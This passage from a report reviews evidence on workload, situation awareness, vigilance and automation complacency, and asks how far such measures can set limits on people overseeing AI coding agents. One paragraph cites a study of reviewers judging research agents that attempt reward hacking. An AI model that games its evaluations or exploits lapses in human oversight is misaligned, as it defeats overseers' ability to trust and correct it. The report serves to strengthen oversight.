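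Measures can all respond to workload and still disagree, because the response appears in the average of 150 people, while the disagreement is about which of those people are under the most strain. Suppose a company uses each of two unrelated measures to pick the 15 most heavily loaded of 150 employees. On average, only one or two people will be on both lists. Either measure might correctly show that the workforce was busier in June than in May, but the company would send almost entirely different people home to rest depending on which measure it used. Matthews and colleagues therefore advise particular caution when assessing an individual operator.

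Babaei and colleagues found a similar problem with questionnaires. They compared NASA-TLX with the newer Multiple Resources Questionnaire on a typical computing task, and found little evidence that the two agreed or that they detected the differences designers care about. But this was one experiment, and Hart's survey covers two decades in which NASA-TLX was mostly sensitive to changes that researchers made on purpose. The questionnaire can probably detect a large change in difficulty easily but may miss the smaller difference between two versions of an interface.

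Workload also has no fixed relationship to how well people perform, as Hart notes. Someone may do a hard task very well but under great strain, and watching a screen on which nothing happens can be exhausting too. People can reduce their workload by dropping tasks or lowering their standards, which is a particular problem when measuring oversight. An engineer who stops reading code changes carefully may truthfully report that the job has become easier, and a rule that required a low workload score would reward the change.

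### How well awareness predicts performance

SAGAT and SPAM use questions with right and wrong answers, so they avoid some of these problems. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) examined 243 studies and found the two methods equally good at predicting performance. They differed in sensitivity, meaning how often a measure detected an expected difference, such as one between displays or levels of training. By Endsley's count, SAGAT was sensitive in 94% of cases and SPAM in 64%. Real-time probes, which are questions asked during the task without timing the answers, were sensitive in 73%.

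Endsley has an obvious interest in SAGAT's success, but the more serious objection concerns the counting. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, found that Endsley gave a paper full marks for predicting performance if at least one of its results was statistically significant, however many others were not. The typical paper reported three results from 24 people. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that, if the true correlation between awareness and performance is 0.29, a study of that size has a 41% chance of finding a significant result on any one attempt. With three independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

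1 − (1 − 0.41)³ = 0.79

Nearly four in five papers would receive the top score even though most individual attempts would fail. The sensitivity figures used a similar rule, so SAGAT's 94% is probably too high as well.

Endsley estimated the strength of the relationship by averaging only the significant results. Bakdash and colleagues used all 241 results reported in 38 of the same papers, including 124 that Endsley had excluded. The average correlation dropped from 0.46 to 0.29. Even this may be too high, because 14 of the papers mentioned 139 further tests without giving the figures, usually because the results were not significant.

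Bakdash and co-workers (2021) then conducted a full meta-analysis of 678 results from 77 papers, covering ten measures of situation awareness, and found an average correlation with performance of 0.26. The last column of the table shows each correlation as the chance that the more aware of two randomly chosen operators also performs better, assuming that awareness and performance both follow a bell curve. If the two were unrelated, the chance would be 50%.

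| Analysis | Average correlation | Variation in performance that awareness accounts for | Chance that the more aware operator performs better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endsley, significant results only | 0.46 | 21% | 65% |
| Bakdash and colleagues, all reported results from 38 papers | 0.29 | 8% | 59% |
| Bakdash, full meta-analysis | 0.26 | 7% | 58% |

Results also vary widely around the average. In the full meta-analysis, the plausible range for an individual result ran from −0.15 to 0.60. Awareness scores may therefore be quite informative in some settings, while in others the people who score better may perform slightly worse. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 265 results from 87 studies, describes the association with performance as moderate and positive. This supports the view that the relationship is real, but not that it is strong enough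 to judge one person by.

Endsley defended the filtering by arguing that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. A controller's knowledge of aircraft altitudes, for example, may have nothing to do with how politely the controller speaks on the radio, and including such unrelated pairs of measures would make awareness look less useful than it is. This is fair, but a researcher has to decide which pairs are relevant before seeing the results. Otherwise, the researcher can dismiss any pair that fails to support the theory as irrelevant.

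SAGAT scores are also likely to correlate only modestly with performance because people can understand a situation perfectly but lack the time or authority to act, or misunderstand it and be lucky. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that SAGAT fails to measure awareness, but it does mean that a regulator can't infer much from awareness scores about whether people will catch errors without a study of the job in question.

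A workload score also cannot replace an awareness score. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose in an inspection task with unmanned vehicles. But the studies in Hart's survey had found mixed results, with some showing a positive correlation between the two, some a negative one and some none. These mixed results make sense if some people work hard because they are keeping track of everything and others because they have lost track.

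### Whether the constructs are real

Some critics think the scores are disappointing because there is nothing definite to measure. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that terms such as situation awareness and complacency are folk models, everyday labels that seem to explain behaviour but only rename it. For example, if an investigator blames a crash on the pilot's loss of situation awareness, and the only evidence for the loss is the crash, the explanation is circular. Dekker and Hollnagel also objected that no observation could refute such models, and that people apply them far beyond the situations where they have been studied.

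Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation are scientifically useful concepts supported by a large body of evidence. They argued that researchers can measure each one separately from performance and use it to make falsifiable predictions. The concepts also help in choosing a remedy, since an overloaded operator needs fewer tasks, while one who has lost track of the situation may need a better display. An operator supervising reliable automation might have a low workload and a perfect record but very poor awareness. That would matter only when the automation failed, so past performance alone would not reveal the danger.

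The reply is convincing against the charge of circularity, at least for SAGAT, because a researcher can establish that a pilot doesn't know the aircraft's altitude before anything goes wrong. It is less convincing for workload. Babaei and colleagues cite a review that found 68 different definitions of workload, and they explain why the disagreement affects how people should use the scores. If workload is a real state that researchers can't observe directly, then questionnaires, heart monitors and reaction times are different ways of detecting it and should agree. But if "workload" is only a convenient name for what a particular instrument measures, each score has its own meaning and nobody should substitute one for another. The results from the simulated vehicle favour the second view, although a defender of the first could say that researchers haven't found good enough measures yet.

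A score can be useful to a regulator without corresponding to anything in the mind, provided that it predicts something people care about. But if a rule limited "workload" without naming an instrument, a company could choose its own, and the evidence suggests that the choice would affect who exceeded the limit. The rule would have to name the instrument and justify the limit by what happens when people exceed it.

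### Attempts to draw a red line

Researchers have tried to find a *red line*, the score above which workload is too high for people to perform properly. In 1988, Gary Reid and Herbert Colle compared SWAT scores with performance and proposed a red line of 40 on the 100-point scale, give or take 10. Their approach was sensible because it tied the limit to the point at which performance began to suffer.

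The uncertainty is large, however, since a band from 30 to 50 covers a fifth of the scale. People also rate the same task very differently. In several experiments with SWAT, the standard deviation of the ratings was more than half their average. If the average for a task is 40 and the standard deviation is 20, roughly a third of people will rate it below 20 or above 60, and about half will exceed a limit of 40, although everyone did the same work. The red line might still be useful for a group's average, but as a limit for individuals it would mostly separate people who give high ratings from people who give low ones.

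NASA-TLX has no accepted red line, meaning a score above which workload is too high. Hart wrote in 2006 that researchers were still "a long way" from one that would work across different tasks, because the ratings are relative. People judge a task against whatever they did just before it and against the other tasks in the study. An engineer who reviews a 500-line change after a morning of trivial ones may rate the workload 75, but might rate it 50 for the same change after a week of much larger ones.

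In *How High is High?*, Grier (2015) collected more than a thousand published workload scores. About a quarter were below 37, half were below 50 and a quarter were above 60. A score of 65 is therefore higher than most, but this doesn't show that it is dangerous, because a percentile depends on which tasks researchers happened to study. If they mostly studied easy ones, people might cope well with a task in the top quarter. Hertzum (2021) reviewed published scores for clinicians, which gives hospitals a closer comparison, but a score that is normal for the profession may still be too high if the whole profession is overworked.

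Workload scores have no standard cut-off for "high", so researchers choose their own. *User Experience Evaluation of a Spinal Surgery Robot* labels scores from 50 to 79 "high", and the surgical study calls 30 "rather high". *From construction machines to remote construction robots* counts anything above 50 as high for its remote-controlled crane. *Construction and evaluation of a predictive model for high mental workload risk*, a study of nurses, sets the limit at 65 because that was roughly the average score in earlier studies of nurses. A score of 55 would therefore count as high for a surgeon or crane operator but not for a nurse. The limit for nurses is also circular, because a cut-off at the average will classify around half of typical nurses as overloaded, however heavy or light their work is.

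The arithmetic behind the scores may also be unsound. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* questions whether it is legitimate to add or average the six ratings. Averaging assumes that the steps on each scale are equal, so a rise in frustration from 20 to 30 adds as much as one from 70 to 80, and that ten points of frustration count as much as ten points of time pressure. Nobody has established either assumption, and the scale's developers conceded that the intervals might not be equal. In practice the averages still distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, so the objection matters less when comparing widely different scores than when a single point decides whether a limit has been crossed.

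### Comparing designs and setting limits

Studies using the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB) illustrate the difference between ranking tasks by workload and setting a workload limit. In this simulator, a person handles several cockpit-like jobs at once, and researchers can make them easier or harder. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* compares scores on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire from 19 papers. The hard version scored at least 20 points more than the easy one, and 37 points more on average, so the questionnaire ranked the two versions correctly. But scores ranged from 10 to 56 for the easy versions and from 45 to 77 for the hard ones, so a score of 50 could have come from either, even with the same software and questionnaire.

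Ranking designs works because the same people can try both, so their personal habits cancel out. In this invented example, three engineers rate two review tools.

| Engineer | Current tool | New tool | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 70 | 58 | −12 |
| Second | 45 | 34 | −11 |
| Third | 28 | 17 | −11 |
| Average | 48 | 36 | −11 |

All three engineers find the new tool easier by a similar amount, which is decent evidence in its favour even though their scores differ by more than 40 points. A limit of 50 per person would not distinguish between the tools, because the first engineer would exceed it with both and the other two would exceed it with neither.

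NASA-TLX and SWAT can be used to compare two designs if the same people use both in random order and the difference is fairly large. SAGAT can too, if the questions are equally hard for both designs and the work can be simulated and stopped. SPAM is an option when the work can't be stopped, though a slow answer may mean that the person was busy rather than unaware. Secondary-task and physiological measures are also suitable for comparing the same person under different conditions. SART can show only which design makes people feel better informed. In every case, it makes sense to measure performance as well, since a tool might reduce workload by encouraging people to check less.

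None of these instruments has an absolute limit that would hold across companies and kinds of work. SAGAT and SPAM give a percentage of correct answers or a time in seconds, which have a more definite meaning than questionnaire ratings, but the percentage depends on the questions. A company could raise its score from 60% to 90% by asking about things everyone knows, so a requirement of 80% would be meaningless unless it also specified the questions.

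A nuclear regulator could set a narrower limit, such as requiring every operator to be able to say within ten seconds which reactor has shut down. This absolute standard is defensible because the operator needs that fact to respond safely. It is more like an exam question than a psychological scale, and it doesn't depend on a general theory of situation awareness.

Workload scores could also support a local limit if a company calibrated them. It might collect NASA-TLX ratings from its reviewers for several months, plant known faults in the work they review, and find the score above which they miss more faults. The company would have to repeat this whenever the work changed substantially, and watch for reviewers who misreported their workload once a limit depended on it. But by then it would also have the reviewers' catch rates, which measure oversight capacity much more directly. The workload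 score would be most useful as an early warning, because reviewers could give the six ratings every day in less than a minute, whereas it takes weeks to plant enough faults to detect a drop in the catch rate.

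## How oversight degrades as automation does more and runs faster

A company calibrating its own limit would plot its reviewers' catch rate against their workload, their hours on duty or the share of the job that agents do, and look for a point where the rate drops sharply. The threshold belongs just before that point, if there is one. If the rate declines gradually instead, any threshold is a compromise between safety and output, and reasonable people could disagree about where to set it. Experimenters have found several ways in which oversight gets worse, but hardly any sharp drops.

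### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft watched for German submarines on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more radar blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his clock test, a pointer moved around a blank dial in small, regular steps and occasionally made a double jump, which people had to report. Detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*.

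Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. In many later experiments it was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Performance then levels off instead of failing at a recognisable point, and the level differs a great deal between tasks. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces results from three laboratories that presented signals at similar rates. In one, the share of signals people caught fell from about 85% to about 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%. A rule that stopped work when the share dropped below 70% would have done so quickly in those two laboratories but never in the first.

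The point at which performance declines also varies. The National Academies describe an experiment in which people watching three displays at once got worse from the first signal. In other experiments, people watched 6 to 36 sources for hours and their performance barely declined, although they missed many signals throughout. The FAA tested 52 people for two hours on a simulated, highly automated radar display, and they took longer to notice changes as the session went on.

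Rest is a fairly dependable remedy for the decline in vigilance. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive did nothing. These results support limits on how long people watch continuously, such as the 20-minute stints at airport X-ray machines, more than they support a limit on any workload score.

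Researchers still disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling signals from everything else, or they may just become less willing to report a doubtful one. *Signal detection theory* separates the two by using false alarms as well as hits. Let *z* convert a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Then:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

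criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A person with higher sensitivity discriminates better, and one with a higher criterion wants more evidence before raising an alarm. In this invented example, a reviewer's hit rate falls from 80% to 65% for two reasons.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the shift | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
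| End, if the reviewer has become more cautious about raising alarms | 65% | 4% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| End, if the reviewer has become worse at spotting faults | 65% | 20% | 1.2 | 0.2 |

A manager could help the cautious reviewer by making it easier to raise doubts, but the other reviewer needs a rest, a better tool or less work. A threshold based only on the hit rate would not distinguish between them.

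Klein and Feltmate trace how explanations of the decline have changed. By 1977 most studies attributed it mainly to a higher criterion. In 1995 a meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity usually fell as well, typically by about half a standard deviation. Critics replied in 2016 that many modern tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms. Since false alarms cannot fall any further, a reviewer who becomes more cautious loses only hits, and the formula wrongly gives a lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that this can happen but consider it unwarranted to dismiss every loss of sensitivity. A 2021 experiment that avoided the problem found lower sensitivity, a higher criterion and more lapses of attention. With all three changing at once, performance is unlikely to break down after the same number of minutes in every job.

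### Reliance on consistent automation

Mackworth's subjects looked for the signals unaided, whereas someone who supervises automation is usually checking a machine that already does this, and may have other work to do.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well 40 people monitored an automatic system in a simple flight simulator over four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while the system watched for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

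After about 20 minutes, participants using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those using automation with variable reliability. Some of the first group had a consistently poor system, so consistency itself, and not only high reliability, seems to have led people to monitor it less. That makes it hard to base a threshold on reliability, such as requiring extra checks once agents succeed 95% of the time.

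When participants no longer had the steering and fuel tasks, they noticed failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This is good evidence for limiting how many other tasks an overseer has. It also suggests that people neglect automation because they are dividing limited attention, not because they have lost the ability to monitor it.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that such experiments do not show complacency unless the researcher can say how often people ought to have looked. If each failure shows on a display for 10 seconds and an operator, busy with two other tasks, looks every 20 seconds, the operator will catch only half the failures, even if every look is perfect. When failures are rare and the other tasks are important, that may be a sensible way to divide the time. The objection is a good reason not to blame the operator, but it doesn't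 help people who depend on the failures being caught. The same reasoning also implies that detection declines smoothly, because an operator who looks half as often catches half as many failures.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, review the research and conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They conclude that *automation bias*, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or fail to act because it gave none, also affects both groups, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. A company therefore can't assume that its senior engineers are exempt from either.

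### Faults that hardly ever occur

People are also more likely to miss things that seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered, luggage-like images for tools. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*.

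Some of this is what a rational reviewer would do. Suppose a share *p* of code changes is faulty. To minimise the total cost of mistakes, a reviewer should flag a change only if the evidence favours a fault by at least this ratio:

required ratio = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If a missed fault and a false alarm are equally bad, the ratio is 1 when half the changes are faulty and 99 when one in a hundred is. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 who followed this rule would catch 84% of faults in the first case and only 10% in the second. Wolfe's volunteers shifted far less. If a missed fault is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio in the second case falls back to 1, and the reviewer should flag changes as readily as in the first. The prevalence effect is therefore most worrying where faults are rare and very harmful.

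Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this on radiologists at work in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported noticing the additions. Six of them later read all 100 in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer.

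The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. By the formulas above, the criterion rose as expected, from about −0.3 in the laboratory to 0.2 in the clinic. Sensitivity also fell, from about 1.8 to 1.4, which is more surprising because most research attributes the prevalence effect to the criterion alone. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because the radiologists were also in a different place and knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues think motivation is an unlikely explanation, because people should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

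The effect may be much stronger for the rarest kinds of target. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches of simulated luggage in a game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared in fewer than 0.15% of searches. Players found those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of searches.

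An average catch rate can hide such a gap. If reviewers catch 92% of common faults and 27% of a rare type, and 99 of every 100 planted faults are common, their overall rate is 91%. They would pass a 90% threshold while missing nearly three-quarters of the rare faults, which might be the ones that worry the regulator most.

Some findings are more reassuring. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses were hasty answers that people corrected when given the chance. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe several tasks in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right.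 In some classification tasks without feedback, people became more willing to flag a category as it became rarer. Code reviewers seldom learn right away what they have missed, so the effect on them may be weaker than in Wolfe's experiment.

There is no reliable remedy for missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was mixing in short bursts with many targets and giving feedback during them, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

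These effects can distort a seeded-error test, because planting faults makes them more common and revealing each one gives reviewers feedback. If an evaluator plants faults in 5% of changes when the natural rate is 0.1%, reviewers may well catch a larger share during the test than they did before. A company should therefore plant faults at a low and steady rate, but collecting enough of them then takes a long time, as it did for Evans and colleagues.

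### Skills that fade or never form

Attention, reliance and rarity can affect even someone who knows the job perfectly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation also erodes that knowledge. She was writing about industrial plants, where operators who once controlled a process by hand now watched a computer do it. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than routine control, but operators who rarely control the process get less practice. Bainbridge also pointed out that operators at the time had learned the job by hand, and later generations would not. The most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, might therefore require the greatest investment in training.

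Some of the first field evidence on whether using AI erodes human skill comes from doctors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

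If the AI caused this, doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies lost a noticeable amount of skill within three months. But the researchers did not assign procedures to AI at random, so the doctors may have used it for different patients, and the detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as on the doctor's skill. The doctors were also busier, which could explain some of the fall. Counting those with AI, the centres carried out 1,382 procedures in the later period, 74% more than in the earlier one. The study justifies looking for loss of skill elsewhere, but it is not strong enough to set a limit on how much people may use AI.

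Programmers who learn with AI may never acquire the skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50%, against 67% for the others, and the largest difference was on debugging questions. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could have been due to chance.

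Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study, and Bodkin and colleagues cite it in support of comprehension audits. But it measured only one short session with a new tool, so it doesn't show that experienced engineers forget what they already know, or how far the assisted group would have caught up in a month. Those who asked the assistant to explain things scored better than those who let it do the work, so how people used it also seems to have mattered. But participants chose how to use it, so the better scorers may already have been stronger or keener programmers.

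Both studies compare two conditions, with AI and without, or before and after, so neither could reveal a tipping point even if one existed. To find one, researchers would have to follow people with different amounts of unaided practice and test them repeatedly. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends regular work without AI, much as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. That is sensible, and a regulator could require it, but there is little evidence on how many hours would be enough.

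### The higher the tree, the harder it falls

Researchers who study automation distinguish between helping people see what is happening and deciding what to do. They divide the work a machine can take on into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The *degree of automation* is higher if a machine takes on later stages or does more within a stage. For example, a medical system that recommends a treatment has a higher degree of automation than one that only diagnoses.

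In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues expect that as the degree of automation rises, people and machines together will do better in routine work but worse when the automation fails. This is called the "lumberjack effect" because a tall tree falls harder than a short one. The team had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation.

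Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and counted differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated a rank correlation, which would be +1 if a measure always rose with the degree of automation and −1 if it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
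| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The pattern fits the prediction, although individual results vary. Five of the nine experiments with breakdowns found that people did worse after more automation, and most of the others found little or no difference. The figure for situation awareness is harder to interpret because it combines SAGAT and questionnaire results with counts of certain mistakes, such as following the automation's wrong advice, which the researchers treated as signs of lost awareness. Those counts show that people made more mistakes, but not that lost awareness was the cause.

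The meta-analysis also comes closest to identifying a recognisable point at which oversight degrades. Six experiments compared automation that analyses information with automation that also selects the action. In these, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This is plausible, because people who still choose each action have to keep the situation in mind. A regulator could turn it into a rule, for example by requiring that an engineer decides which experiment to run next. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak support for drawing a legal boundary there. The correlations also don't measure how steep the decline is, because they use only the order of the results.

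Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) therefore tested licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, where crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, and neither workload nor performance after a failure changed as expected. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued earlier, in an exchange about models of automation, that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so predictions from one may not hold for the other.

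Wickens and colleagues reply that the study was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, but the automation that guided crews through a procedure kept working. One would expect good guidance to help with a broken valve. They also object to how the study measured awareness. Operators were asked how important various readings were, which an experienced operator could answer without knowing their current values. The study did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each group, it could have missed a real difference. Operators also reported feeling more out of touch with the process at higher degrees of automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning discounted these reports.

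The point about the valve is convincing and removes much of the evidence against a loss of performance when automation fails, but it is not evidence that professionals suffer such a loss. Wickens and colleagues accept that few studies of real operators existed in 2013 and that the question remains open. For AI development, two situations need separate tests. In one, agents help engineers deal with a fault somewhere else, and more automation may be a benefit. In the other, the agents' own work is at fault, and the engineers have to notice.

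### What speed does on its own

An agent that starts choosing its own experiments has a higher degree of automation, whereas running the same experiments in half the time only makes it faster. A new model often brings both changes, so a company whose reviewers begin to miss more faults after an upgrade may not know which change is responsible.

The closest evidence on speed comes from vigilance experiments that vary the *event rate*, which is how often a person has to inspect something. According to the National Academies, people detect fewer signals and respond more slowly at high event rates, and their performance usually declines more steeply over time. If events come twice as fast but the number of signals stays the same, each event is half as likely to be a signal, so the prevalence effect could explain the result. Several experimenters therefore raised the number of signals in proportion,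 and people still did worse at the faster rate.

One of these experiments, which Parasuraman published in 1979, shows how much the decline in sensitivity over time depends on the task. People listened to sounds at 15 or 30 a minute for 45 minutes. Some had to notice a tone hidden in a burst of noise, while others had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which meant remembering its usual loudness. Sensitivity fell over time only for people who had to remember the usual loudness and heard the sounds at the faster rate.

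The 1995 meta-analysis also found mixed results. It estimated how much sensitivity would decline at rates from 5 to 60 events a minute. As the rate rose, the estimated decline grew from almost nothing to between half and one standard deviation for two of the four types of task, and shrank slightly for the other two. Reviewing code against a remembered design might resemble the types where the decline grew, but that is a guess, since all these tasks involved simple sights and sounds.

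Doubling the event rate also means that people either inspect twice as many events or work for half as long. Parasuraman kept the session length the same, so his faster group heard twice as many sounds and twice as many signals. A thorough study would make both comparisons and also control whether people could set their own pace. In a vigilance experiment, the next event arrives whether or not the person is ready, whereas a code reviewer can let the queue grow for a while.

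Studies of real work rarely separate these factors. Screeners missed more abnormalities when they examined more than 100 machine-read slides a day, but they probably also spent less time on each slide. The naval experiment varied the number of missiles people supervised (8, 12 or 16) but not how fast each one moved. Complacency and degree-of-automation experiments mostly vary how reliable the machine is or what it does.

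Time pressure has received little attention, even in research on rare targets. Caruso and colleagues tested time limits because the previous meta-analysis had left time limits out. They expected short limits to make people more reluctant to report a target, since an earlier experiment had reduced that reluctance by forcing people to wait before answering. But slowing people down was one of the remedies that failed for Wolfe and colleagues. Extra time probably helps when people miss things through haste, but much less when they don't expect to find anything. The same may be true of a 14-day wait before a company uses a new model.

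### Low workload and poor oversight

In the 2014 meta-analysis, workload tended to fall along with situation awareness and the ability to take over, but the relationship was loose. In two of the twelve experiments, people rated their workload much higher with more automation. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes similarly mixed findings for drivers. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. But a person with a low workload can still have stopped looking, forgotten how the system works or stopped expecting anything to go wrong.

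A limit on utilisation would miss that person. In an invented example, two engineers work under a rule that caps utilisation at 70%, and an evaluator plants 50 faults in the work each oversees.

| | Reviewer with a long queue | Supervisor of reliable agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time on tasks that need attention | 54 minutes per hour | 9 minutes per hour |
| Utilisation | 90% | 15% |
| Complies with the 70% limit | No | Yes |
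| Planted faults caught | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

The reviewer and the supervisor both miss 40% of the faults, but the rule restricts only the reviewer. It would even allow the company to more than quadruple what the supervisor oversees.

Adding a minimum workload would not fix this. Very reliable agents may need only nine minutes of attention an hour, and an engineer who spends that time well could catch nearly everything. An upper limit is still useful against overload, and the flight simulator experiment suggests that freeing people from other tasks can help them monitor automation. But to detect the supervisor's failure, the rule would also need a minimum catch rate, measured with enough planted faults of the rare and serious kinds to show whether anyone is still looking for them.

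## Whether the measures transfer to people supervising AI agents

The idea of a minimum catch rate comes from airport security screening, and most of the evidence on workload and awareness comes from control rooms and laboratories. Supervising coding agents is a different job, so a measure that works well for a screener or a controller may be of little use for a researcher supervising agents.

### A controller and a researcher

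An air traffic controller is responsible for one sector, while a researcher might start twenty AI agents on a Monday morning, some to fix bugs and others to run experiments that will last until Thursday.

Agents' tasks vary far more than aircraft in how much attention they need. One agent may change a single line while another builds a data pipeline and starts six agents of its own. A cap on agents or code changes per person therefore transfers poorly, as does a fan-out limit. A ceiling on utilisation still works roughly, because utilisation is measured in minutes. Comprehension audits transfer best, because Bodkin and colleagues define the contribution being audited by its purpose and effect, whether it took one code change or hundreds of simultaneous agent runs.

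SAGAT and SPAM score people's answers against a record of the true situation. Evaluators can check an air traffic controller's answer about an aircraft's altitude against radar, but they have no comparable record of whether an experiment's conclusion is sound. Both measures therefore lose most of their value when applied to people supervising AI agents. Seeded-error tests still work because the evaluator knows where the error is.

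Agreement among reviewers is an obvious substitute for a known right answer. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) had three AI reviewers judge research agents' submissions and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 and 0.76 in two settings when the reviewers only had to flag or clear a submission. It dropped to between 0.60 and 0.63 when they also had to separate honest work from uncertain cases, and attempted cheating from successful cheating. The study distinguishes agreement from correctness, as it should, because three reviewers who made the same mistakes would agree perfectly.

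Supervising AI agents also runs on a longer time scale than air traffic control. Two aircraft on converging paths become a problem within minutes, and the controller soon finds out whether the remedy worked. A researcher who accepts a flawed dataset may not learn of the flaw until weeks later, after a model has trained on it. In the meantime, the researcher may do other work and check on the agents occasionally. Heart monitors and button-pressing tasks are of little use here, and a workload rating at the end of the day would blend the supervision with everything else. Records that trace defects back to the reviews that missed them still work, as do oral examinations about what people understood when they approved something.

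The researcher's job also changes quickly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest one in a thousand stretches of unattended work by Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, although the median stayed around 45 seconds. A workload limit that a company calibrated in October might not have suited its heaviest users in January. Comparisons over a short period remain valid, for example if the same reviewers work with the old and new agents in random order. Seeded-error tests also remain valid if evaluators keep replacing the planted errors, because today's agents may never make last year's typical mistakes.

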